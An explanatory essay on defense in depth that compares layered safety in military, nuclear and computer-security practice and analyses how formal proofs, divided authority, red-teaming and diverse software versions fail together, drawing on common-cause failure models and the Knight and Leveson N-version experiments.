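# Defense in depth: combining formal proofs, decentralized design and red-teaming

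## The principle of defense in depth and the three methods to be combined

Defense in depth means protecting a system with several layers, so that the failure of one layer does not cause disaster. A layer is any protective measure that could by itself stop a given failure or attack, such as the containment building around a reactor, a firewall, or a second signature on a bank transfer. The principle matters most in high-assurance systems, such as reactor controls and aircraft software, where builders must give strong evidence that the system will not fail dangerously.

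One proposal for such systems combines mathematical proofs about the software, a design that gives no single part or party full control, and attacks by hired adversaries. It draws mainly on *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017). The combination is attractive because the three methods look very different, so a flaw that escapes one might not escape another. How likely this is to work depends partly on the meaning of defense in depth, a term that soldiers, reactor engineers and computer-security staff have used rather differently.

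### Trenches, reactors and networks

The military strategy of defense in depth gives up ground on purpose. The defender spreads troops and strong points through a deep zone, lets the attacker push in, and counterattacks when the advance loses momentum. At Kursk in 1943, the Red Army drew a German offensive into several prepared lines and struck back once it had stalled. The layers delay and exhaust the enemy, but they achieve little unless a reserve is ready to counterattack.

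In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces how the term entered nuclear engineering. The French and German armies developed the strategy in the First World War, using deep systems of connected trenches. The people responsible for safety at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military term "lines of defense" for their safety measures: trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. If the backup shutdown system failed, a "last ditch" device would wreck the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, again at Hanford, and in 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. A 1957 Commission study of major accidents, which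 the NRC (2016) quotes, had already expressed the idea, stating that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached".

The modern nuclear version has five levels, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out in detail in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Cautious design and good construction prevent abnormal operation, and control and protection systems detect and correct it when it occurs. Engineered safety features, such as emergency cooling, handle the accidents that designers planned for, and accident management limits the ones that go further. The last level is the emergency response outside the plant. Early versions had only three levels, but engineers extended the scheme as they studied severe accidents, including the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979. The IAEA's *Assessment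 of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the five levels.

These levels exist to compensate for human error and broken components. A valve can stick at any time, but a second, separate safeguard will usually be working when it does. The IAEA therefore treats the independence of the levels as a key element of defense in depth. It also warns that a fire, flood or earthquake could both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. When one event or flaw defeats several layers at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Operators also may not run a plant with one layer missing just because the others are in place.

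Even in the nuclear field, the term has not always been used or defined consistently, as Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) concede in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*. For instance, guarding a plant against intruders works differently from guarding it against faults, and is much closer to the trenches than to the five levels. According to *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, the barriers against intruders are not independent, because they all serve to detect or delay someone until a response arrives.

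Computer security borrowed the term from the military and, like the military, faces a thinking opponent. The US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted the idea in *Defense in Depth*, an undated guide that assumes even the best security products have weaknesses and that an adversary will eventually find them. The guide therefore recommends putting several mechanisms in the adversary's way, each with "unique obstacles". Its example is a pair of nested firewalls, one at the outer edge of a network and one further in, each with a system for detecting intrusions. The example is not ideal, because two firewalls of the same make would present the same obstacle twice.

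NITRD's *Assumption Buster Workshop* (2011), an invitation to a debate from the US federal program that coordinates computing research, described layered security as perhaps "a practical way to defer harm rather than a means to security", because determined adversaries can shape an attack to pass through all the layers. It pointed to combat aircraft as a possible model, since their layers do different jobs: stealth prevents detection, radar spots the threat, jammers confuse it, fire extinguishers keep the plane flying, and parachutes save the crew. The organizers wanted to provoke an argument, and they cited a decade of intrusions without analyzing any.

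Small (2011) goes further in *Defense in Depth*, a paper for a professional certificate, arguing that companies copied the army's layers and dropped the rest of the strategy. He is right that companies and armies face different conditions. An attacker on another continent loses no strength with distance, and a company cannot lawfully counterattack, so an intruder it throws out tries again. His evidence against layering is weaker, because it consists of well-known breaches, which do not show how many attacks the layers stopped.

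### The Swiss cheese model

The most familiar picture of layered protection comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who studied how accidents happen in organizations. He compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes for its weaknesses. Some holes come from active failures, such as an operator pressing the wrong button. Others come from latent conditions, such as a poor design decision or a chronically understaffed night shift, which can lie dormant for years. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in every slice briefly line up and let a hazard through.

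The model has been very useful in getting investigators to look past the last person who touched the controls, but it doesn't explain why the holes line up. A flood can open the same hole in several slices at once, and an attacker can study the slices and wait for an alignment or create one. The diagram makes it easy to assume that the slices move independently and by chance, so that adding a few more seems to make disaster vanishingly unlikely. It also leaves out the possibility that a layer does harm, by adding complexity or encouraging people to be less careful, and it provides no numbers.

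### Proofs, divided power and hired attackers

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the program must do. For example, the specification of a program that receives two whole numbers and returns the larger needs two clauses, that the result is at least as large as each input and that it equals one of them. With numbers of 32 binary digits, there are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, and a tester who tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years. A proof covers them all with two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first and both clauses hold. Otherwise, it returns the second and both clauses hold.

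Without the second clause, a program that ignores its inputs and always returns the largest number the machine can store would satisfy the specification. The proof checker would correctly accept it, even though the program is useless.

A proof also depends on its trusted computing base, which is everything it assumes to be correct. This includes the chip, the mathematical model of the chip, the proof checker and often the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions. Despite these assumptions, the method works on real systems. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls access to memory and devices). Its proof assumes, among other things, that the model of the hardware is accurate.

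Decentralized design covers two separate ideas, and it helps to keep them apart.

One method is to divide authority among the components of a system. Most computers run each program with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a routine that sorts a list can also delete that person's files. Miller and Tulloh (2016), in *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, describe the alternative, the principle of least authority, which says that whoever makes a request should hand over only the rights needed to fulfill it. Banks similarly separate traders from the staff who settle and record the trades, so that fraud requires two people to conspire. Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995, had let one trader, Nick Leeson, do both jobs.

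Object capabilities build least authority into software. A capability is an unforgeable reference to one thing, such as a file, that also serves as permission to use it. Only components that hold the reference can use the file, and they can pass the reference to other components. If a photo editor receives a capability only for the picture its user selects, a flaw in the editor endangers that picture rather than the whole disk. Access control lists, which are more common, record which accounts may open each file, so every program running under a permitted account gets access whether it needs it or not.

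The other idea is to divide control among the people or organizations that operate a system, usually through replication and voting. For example, four companies could each keep a copy of a ledger and count a payment only if three copies agree. One corrupt company could then neither forge a payment nor block an honest one. Bitcoin and Ethereum do this on a large scale, with thousands of computers maintaining each public ledger. According to Peterson and colleagues, making either one misbehave would require a supermajority of participants to act in ways that everyone could see were illegitimate.

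Neither kind of division replaces the other. Capabilities keep a faulty photo editor away from the tax records, but they don't stop an administrator who controls the whole machine. Voting among the four companies limits what that administrator can do, but if all four run the same program with the same bug, they will agree on the wrong balance.

In red-teaming, skilled people or AI systems attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its flaws. A hospital might ask a team to reach its patient records by any lawful route. The team could skip the well-tested login page, phone the help desk posing as a doctor, and get a new password. No proof about the login page would have covered that call. Fuzzing is a cheaper related method, in which an automated tool feeds a program large numbers of partly random inputs to make it crash. A successful attack is clear evidence of a flaw, but a failure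 to find one is much harder to interpret, because it depends on the attackers' skill, how long they had, and what the owner put off limits.

### The proposal to combine them

Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann wrote their paper for the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit. Their ultimate aim was to reduce the risks from advanced nanotechnology and from artificial general intelligence, by which they meant AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. They thought reducing either risk required trustworthy software, and they distrusted any remedy that put one party in charge. Their political model was the US Constitution. In their reading, its drafters cared more about avoiding tyranny than about creating an ideal government, and set the branches against one another knowing this would make government slower and less efficient.

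For software, they singled out seL4 as the best example of a kernel that seems secure, because it has a formal proof and has withstood a red-team attack. A proof covers every input, but it assumes that its specification and trusted computing base are correct. A red team attacks the real machine and can target those assumptions, though it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, passing both is strong evidence that a system is correct. How strong depends on how often the red team also misses a flaw that the proof missed, which can't be determined from a description of the methods.

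Miller and Tulloh (2017), in *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, a set of slides that shares its title with their earlier abstract, make the same argument on a smaller scale, with code review and testing in place of proof and attack. A loop that runs one step too many looks fine to a reviewer but fails its tests, while a loop with an extra condition that takes effect only when a certain variable equals 72374928 passes all its tests but looks weird to a reviewer. They also recall an exercise from Ka-Ping Yee's 2007 dissertation on voting machines. Yee wrote about 400 lines of deliberately simple code, with a justification for each line, and reviewers searched it for three malicious bugs. No reviewer, including one of the two presenters, found all three. The exercise is good evidence that review alone can miss a planted flaw, but it did not measure whether tests would have caught what the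 reviewers missed. The two loops are examples chosen to fit the argument.

The more general form of the proposal is a table of six techniques, which Peterson and colleagues took from Miller and Tulloh. The table borrows the terms "principal" and "agent" from economics for the party that makes a request and the party that carries it out. Either can be a person or a program.

| Technique | What the principal does | Between people | Between programs |
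|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent | Decides whom to rely on | Trademarks | Code only from trusted developers |
| Inspect internals | Checks how the agent works before it acts | Accounting controls | Type checking, formal verification |
| Allow actions | Limits what the agent is able to do | Law and contracts | Access control, least authority |
| Explain request | States what it wants in shared terms | Language | Well-designed interfaces |
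| Reward cooperation | Makes good behavior pay | Prices and wages | Objectives in machine learning |
| Monitor effects | Watches the results and adjusts | Reviews and complaints | Testing |

Miller and Tulloh examine the pairing of rights and incentives in detail. The most dangerous actions are those that would harm the principal and benefit the agent. Payment alone often cannot remove the temptation at a reasonable cost. Limiting the agent's rights to the exact minimum would remove it, but that is too hard in practice. They recommend a looser limit that prevents the tempting harms and tolerates some others. For example, a courier who receives a parcel but no house key cannot burgle the house. He can still drop the parcel, but he gains nothing by doing so. He could also steal it, so the sender chooses a firm with a good reputation.

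This is sensible advice for couriers, but it assumes that the principal knows what the agent stands to gain. An attacker who has taken over a component has his own motives, and may want to cause harm that would have served no purpose for the original program.

Peterson and colleagues hope that such arrangements will yield "structural strength built out of individually breakable parts". Their table supports combining techniques in general more than it supports combining proofs, decentralized design and red teams in particular. It includes formal verification and least authority, but it has no entry for dividing control among operators and no separate entry for red-teaming, which is close to testing.

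Proofs have one advantage that the other methods lack. The paper argues that formal security, where it holds, does not depend on the attacker's intelligence, so a system that is really secure today would remain so against a far more capable AI. A clean report from a human red team does not guarantee this. But a clever attacker could still target the trusted computing base, even when the proof itself is sound. The paper raises the possibility that a manufacturer has built a trap door into a chip, which no current proof about software can defend against. It suggests using an open processor design, laid out at random on reprogrammable chips so that no one could corrupt most of them without detection. This would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten, and the paper estimates that a 3 percent penalty is enough to discourage adoption in the industry.

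A grid can show how the methods address the same danger. A system's components run down the side, its valuable files run across the top, and a filled square means that a component could damage a file. Ten components with access to ten files fill a hundred squares. If least authority confines each component to the one file it works on, ten squares remain. A proof that five of those components behave correctly leaves five to worry about. The red team looks for squares that the owners left blank by mistake, and dividing control among operators means that several of them would have to act together to cause damage. Real systems are messier, largely because old software often needs broad access to run.

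The table below turns the proposal into claims that evidence can contradict. Decentralized design takes up two rows, one for each of its meanings.

| Method | What it covers | What it assumes | How it fails | What could catch the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Every input, within the specification | The specification captures what people need; the trusted computing base is correct | A missing clause; hardware that departs from its model | Red-teaming of the real machine; least authority, to limit the damage |
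| Authority divided among components | Damage from a faulty or hijacked component | The kernel enforces the boundaries; the rights granted are narrow | A kernel bug; rights that are too broad; harm within the rights granted | Formal verification of the kernel; red-teaming of the permissions |
| Control divided among operators | A minority of faulty or dishonest operators | Most operators are honest and do not fail together | The same bug in every copy; collusion | Formal verification of the shared program; red-teaming of the operators and the voting rules |
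| Red-teaming | Routes the designers overlooked, including people and hardware | The team matches a real adversary in skill, time and freedom | A rare flaw goes unfound; a later attacker is better | Formal verification, for flaws within its specification; least authority, to contain the rest |

Everything in the last column depends on two conditions. The other method has to cover the same part of the system. For example, a proof about a kernel cannot catch a flaw that a red team missed in a web application running on top of it. The people who apply the other method also must not share the misunderstanding that produced the flaw. If the engineers who wrote the specification also brief the red team, the specification and the briefing may both omit a threat the engineers never thought of.

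## The probability that several layers fail together

Suppose two layers each miss one attack in a hundred. If their failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure does not change the odds of the other failing, both miss one attack in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). A third independent layer with the same miss rate would reduce this to one in a million.

The arithmetic is fine, but the independence is doubtful. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, adds a common cause to the calculation:

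P = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

Here q_cc is the probability that a common cause defeats both layers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each layer fails by itself when no common cause is present. If q₁ and q₂ are both 0.01 and q_cc is 0.001, the probability that both layers fail is P = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011. That is eleven times the probability if the layers failed independently, even though the common cause is only one-tenth as likely as either layer failing by itself.

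In the formula, making the common cause rarer lowers P more than improving or adding a layer does. Making the common cause ten times rarer lowers P from 0.0011 to 0.0002. Making the second layer ten times more reliable lowers it only to 0.00101, and adding a third layer that the same common cause can defeat lowers it only to just over 0.001.

Layers that look very different can still fail from a common cause. At the collider, a fault may show up first in the current of a magnet, then in the position of the beam, and then as particles escaping from the beam, and separate instruments monitor each of these. But Sakharov points out that different monitoring systems may rely on the same beam dump, the equipment that safely removes the beam, so if the dump fails, none of those systems can remove the beam safely.

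### Estimating common causes

The simplest way to put a number on common causes is the beta-factor model. It takes the total failure probability q of one component and attributes a fraction β to causes that disable every component in the group. The rest of its failures are its own. For two components, the chance of joint failure is roughly

P ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01 and β = 10 percent, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, almost the same as in the example above. A β of only 1 percent would still double the independent figure. The model is convenient because it needs only one extra number, but it is crude for larger groups. According to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a software maker's manual, it leaves out every case between one component failing and all of them failing. For example, it cannot represent an event that disables two pumps out of four.

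Analysts of US nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, such as one based on alpha factors. Each alpha factor is the share of failure events that disable a given number of components in a group, such as exactly one or exactly two. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimate that 1.07 percent of events in which motor-driven pumps fail to start disable two pumps together. Among failures with environmental causes, such as debris or high temperatures, the share is 3.5 percent.

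These small percentages matter more as the pumps become more reliable. If each pump in a pair fails to start once in a thousand demands, the pair produces about two failure events per thousand demands. If 1.07 percent of those events are joint failures, both pumps fail together about 2 times in 100,000 demands. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail about once in a million demands. Halving the failure rate of both pumps would halve the first figure and quarter the second, doubling the ratio between them.

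The estimates are based on real failures, which are becoming rarer. US plants recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make future estimates increasingly difficult. They also report that work on estimates for digital control systems is still exploratory. Software makes the problem harder because two programs can fail together even when they share no parts, power supply or programmers.

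### Why separately built programs fail together

Two programmers who have never met may both mishandle February 29 because leap years are easy to get wrong. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), formalizes this observation as a theorem.

Programmers might write many different programs to meet one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on it. θ is high for hard inputs and near zero for easy ones. If someone picks a program at random and gives it a random input from normal use, the chance of failure is p, the average of θ over all inputs.

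Now pick two programs separately and give both the same input. On a particular input x, the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of one program had no influence on the choice of the other. Over all inputs, the chance of joint failure is therefore the average of θ². The average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ cannot be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, separately built programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

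Inputs that are hard for every program can make joint failure much more likely than independence would suggest. Suppose that 99 percent of inputs cause no trouble, and that each of the remaining 1 percent has a 50 percent chance of making any given program fail. One program then fails on 0.5 percent of all inputs. If two programs fail independently on the hard inputs, they fail together on a quarter of them, or 0.25 percent of all inputs. Assuming independence across all inputs would give 0.5 percent of 0.5 percent, or 0.0025 percent, which is a hundred times too low.

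The two programs in this example do not affect each other. Eckhardt and Lee compare them to a pair of coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25. Two tails are weak evidence that the second condition applied, just as one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard.

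Even very reliable programs can fail together more often than independence predicts, because independence depends on how much θ varies, not on how low it is. In one of the report's calculations, about 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and the rest cause between 1 and 10 percent of programs to fail. A single program then fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five programs that decide by majority vote fail about a hundred times less often than one, but if their failures were independent, they would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, when five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to make up this distribution because nobody had measured a real one, so the numbers are much less certain than the theorem.

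Voting can even make failure more likely. If an input would cause 60 percent of all possible programs to fail, every pair of programs added to the vote raises the probability of a wrong majority.

All of this concerns averages over the programs people might have written. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, but this is hard to know in advance. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for ultrareliable systems. Checking a target of one joint failure in a billion runs would take billions of runs. Independence is easier to test in less reliable programs, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson did in the 1980s.

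### Why different methods can do better

The theorem assumes that both programs come from the same population. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later dropped this assumption and gave each development method its own difficulty function, θA and θB. The chance that both programs fail on input x is now θA(x) × θB(x). Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the resulting average, which in slightly simpler notation is

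P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance of the two functions. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose method A fails on 1.8 percent of one half of the inputs and 0.2 percent of the other half, while method B has the opposite pattern. Each fails on 1 percent of inputs overall, but they fail together on only 0.0036 percent, about a third of the 0.01 percent expected if their failures were independent.

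Layers that repeat one method fail together at least as often as independent layers would, but two methods with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often, which is the formal argument for mixing methods.

The same algebra works for finding flaws if x stands for a flaw instead of an input and θ is the probability that a method misses it. The table below gives invented figures for a proof and a red team that examine the same system, on the assumption that their misses are independent within each kind of flaw.

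| Kind of flaw | Share of flaws | Proof misses | Red team misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error that only rare inputs trigger | 50% | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Mistake in the specification or hardware model | 50% | 98% | 30% | 29.4% |
| All flaws | 100% | 50% | 60% | 15.6% |

Each method alone misses many flaws, but only about 16 percent escape both, compared with 30 percent if their misses were independent, because each method tends to catch what the other misses. This changes if a tenth of all flaws involve a threat that neither the proof engineers nor the red team ever considered, so that both always miss them. The share that escapes both methods then rises to 24 percent, and these unconsidered threats account for over 40 percent of the escaped flaws.

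Different invented figures could easily have made the covariance positive. Littlewood and Rushby concede that the difficulty functions are typically unknown and hard to estimate. The formula therefore shows that layers using different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but not that a particular mixture of proofs and red teams does.

### Pairing a tested system with one that may be perfect

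Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which the covariance drops out. Their work grew out of the difficulty of assessing the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, in the early 1990s. The system has two channels, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might plausibly have no design faults.

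In this argument, A is the complex channel and B is the simple one. The probability that A fails on a random demand is pA. The probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, is pB.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so joint failure requires B to be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance of joint failure is then at most the chance that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
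4. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about B and does not vary from one demand to the next. A's failure on this demand therefore carries no information about it, and the two probabilities multiply.

The probability that both channels fail on a demand, P(both fail), is at most pA × pB, where pA is the probability that A fails on a demand and pB is the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails once in a thousand demands and there is a 1 percent chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one failure in 100,000 demands. The failure probabilities of two ordinary channels can't be multiplied this way, because a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard, which makes a failure of B more likely.

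Formal verification is one of the best ways to lower pB, especially if the channel is also very simple. But a valid proof does not guarantee that a channel is perfect in this sense, because the specification may be wrong. In 1997, pilots on American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a well-verified channel, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities.

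The bound also takes both figures as known. In practice, an assessor has to estimate them, and this brings dependence back. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so may trust B less too. For example, suppose there is an even chance that they misunderstood something important:

| | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements understood | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
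| Requirements misunderstood | 0.0019 | 0.019 | 0.0000361 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000181 |

Multiplying the averages of pA and pB gives 0.00001, but the correct average of their product is almost twice as high. This is the Eckhardt and Lee effect again, caused here by the assessor's doubts instead of by difficult inputs. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper on the same kind of two-channel system, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues accept that an assessor's beliefs about the two figures will not be independent.

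Littlewood and Rushby suggest putting all the shared doubts into one term and assuming that, if any of them is justified, both channels are certain to fail. This gives the common-cause formula again, with pA and pB in place of q₁ and q₂. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for the common-cause term, in line with a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends, so the example above comes to about 2 failures in 100,000 demands. Better channels would hardly help, because even if pA and pB were both 1 in 10,000, making their product 1 in 100 million, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

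Shared misunderstandings do happen, which is a reason for caution in arguing for a smaller common-cause term. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The computer controlling fuel transfer could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device was meant to detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea about how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy.

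Another approach, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", assumes nothing about how the assessor's doubts are related. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent sure of the same for pB, can be at least 85 percent sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. That leaves up to a 15 percent chance that the claim is wrong, which is high for a reactor.

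The theorem applies to only some parts of the proposal to combine proofs, decentralized design and red teams. It applies to a complex, heavily tested control system paired with a small, formally verified monitor that can shut the system down. It does not apply to proving and red-teaming the same program, because those are two inspections of one channel. If both inspections miss a flaw, no second channel is running that could catch it.

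### Attackers do not pick inputs at random

Except for the flaw table, these probabilities are averages over the inputs that arrive in normal use, but an attacker chooses the inputs. In the example in which 1 percent of inputs are hard, two programs fail together on 0.25 percent of ordinary inputs. An attacker who can recognize the hard inputs and sends only those will defeat a random pair of programs 25 percent of the time. Once he finds an input that defeats the particular pair he faces, he can reuse it and succeed every time. Security against him therefore depends on whether an input that defeats both programs exists and how hard it is to find, and the rarity of such inputs in normal use is weak evidence of either.

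The bound for the possibly perfect channel also weakens but does not disappear. An attacker who knows a flaw in channel A can trigger it at will, so pA is effectively 1 and only pB remains. In the example, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. But that 1 percent is the chance that B has any flaw, so it does not grow with the number of attempts. If B is perfect, even a brilliant attacker cannot make it fail. Peterson and colleagues similarly argued that formal security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence.

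Even when layers are independent, an attacker who can tell when each one has failed can also beat them one at a time. Suppose a vault has two doors, each with its own random four-digit code. A single guess at both codes has a one in 100 million chance of being right. But a burglar who sees the first door open can then start on the second, so he needs at most 10,000 tries for each door, or 20,000 in total. A single lock that required all eight digits at once, and gave no hint of partial success, could take him up to 100 million tries.

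### Hybrid cryptography

Cryptographers know how to build something like the eight-digit lock. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari, 2026) analyzes a system in which two parties agree on two secret keys, each by a different method. One method, post-quantum cryptography, relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The other, quantum key distribution, relies on the physics of the signals that carry the key. The system then mixes the two keys into a single session key, which protects the messages.

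A simple way to mix two keys is to write both in binary and flip the digits of the first wherever the second has a one. If the first key is random and secret, an attacker who knows the second still learns nothing about the result, because each of its digits is equally likely to be zero or one. The same holds if he knows the first key and not the second. Practical systems use more elaborate mixing functions, but a similar theorem applies to them. As long as either key stays secret, the attacker cannot tell the session key from a random string, except with negligible probability.

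This worst-case guarantee holds for any attack within the model's limits, even if the two schemes do not fail independently. It requires a sound mixing function, and the basic version also assumes that the attacker cannot choose one key based on the other. Protocols for voting among copies of a system also give a worst-case guarantee, as long as no more than a fixed number of the copies misbehave.

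The theorem does not estimate how much safer two schemes are than one. For that, Alotaibi and colleagues need the probability that an attacker gets both keys, and they arrive at the same common-cause formula as Sakharov. They prove that adding a second scheme cuts the risk by a factor of at most 1 + a/c, where a is the probability that the first scheme fails by itself and c is the probability of a common cause. A common cause may exist because both schemes run on the same computer, have the same administrator, or use the same signing key to confirm who is at the other end. If a and c are equal, even a perfect second scheme can only halve the risk.

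In the paper's illustration, the post-quantum scheme fails by itself with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and the quantum scheme with a probability of about 1 in a million. If the two schemes share the signing key, computers and administrators, the attacker gets both keys with a probability of about 1 in 3,100. Separate signing keys reduce this to 1 in 13,000, and separating the computers and administrators as well brings it close to 1 in a billion. Most of the improvement therefore comes from separating computers and administrators, which is an ordinary operational measure. The paper assumes these probabilities without measuring them, so they illustrate the formula rather than any real network.

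If an attacker can afford to attack either scheme but not both, he will rarely get both keys, so the schemes will fail together less often than if their failures were independent. A defender would need to know a lot about the attacker's finances to rely on this.

Alotaibi and colleagues prove that a hybrid system has no security advantage over post-quantum cryptography alone if it silently continues with only the post-quantum key when its quantum link fails. This fallback would be sensible if links failed only by accident, but an attacker can block the link on purpose and so remove the second layer without anyone being alerted. They recommend treating a failed quantum link as a failed session and reporting it, even though this makes the service easier to interrupt.

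Few other layers have a theorem like this. A cryptographer can prove that the session key stays hidden if either scheme works, because secrecy has an exact mathematical definition. Malicious email has no equally exact definition, so nobody can prove that a filter stops all of it. Two filters together would stop every malicious email if either one did, but if each catches only 99 percent, an attacker needs just one message that gets past both. The attacker could also avoid the filters by phoning the help desk and deceiving the staff.

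## Experiments on whether separately built programs fail independently

The theory predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, but it can't predict how much more often. The best-known measurement comes from tests of N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting one another. The programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. Supporters of the method hoped that programs written this way would fail independently.

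### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a small anti-missile program. The program receives radar echoes as points on a plane, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Before the experiment, Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

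Each of the 27 programs had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The sets differed because a single set might have filtered out the faults that several programs shared. The programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from a reference program's. The reference program had already been through several million tests. Knight and Leveson estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of operation.

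Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. Three or more programs failed on over half of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those inputs.

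Some of the shared faults were easy to understand. One way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to measure the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the second program's 37 failures were all on inputs where the first failed too. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision that the task required.

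In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so distance did not prevent shared faults. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone.

### The critics and the size of the gain

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, that the problem was too small to allow much variety, and that UCLA's own experiments had produced different results.

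In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were an entry requirement, and the students had already tested their programs themselves. Their six-page specification also left programmers more freedom to write varied programs than the one in UCLA's latest experiment, which ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms.

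UCLA's different results were counts of identical faults. The UCLA team had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance. But a voter compares outputs, and two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence, and their reply is convincing on this point.

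Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a stronger objection, that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failed programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the application. Swedish State Railways ran two programs side by side to control signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement turned the lights red, which is a safe way to fail. An aircraft about to land has no comparable safe fallback. The distinction didn't matter in this experiment, because recounting the votes output by output, so that only matching errors could outvote a correct program, gave the same results.

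NASA's multi-version study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, was the best test of the criticism. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method that Knight and Leveson describe as close to UCLA's. John Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that analyzed the programs. These programs did not fail independently either.

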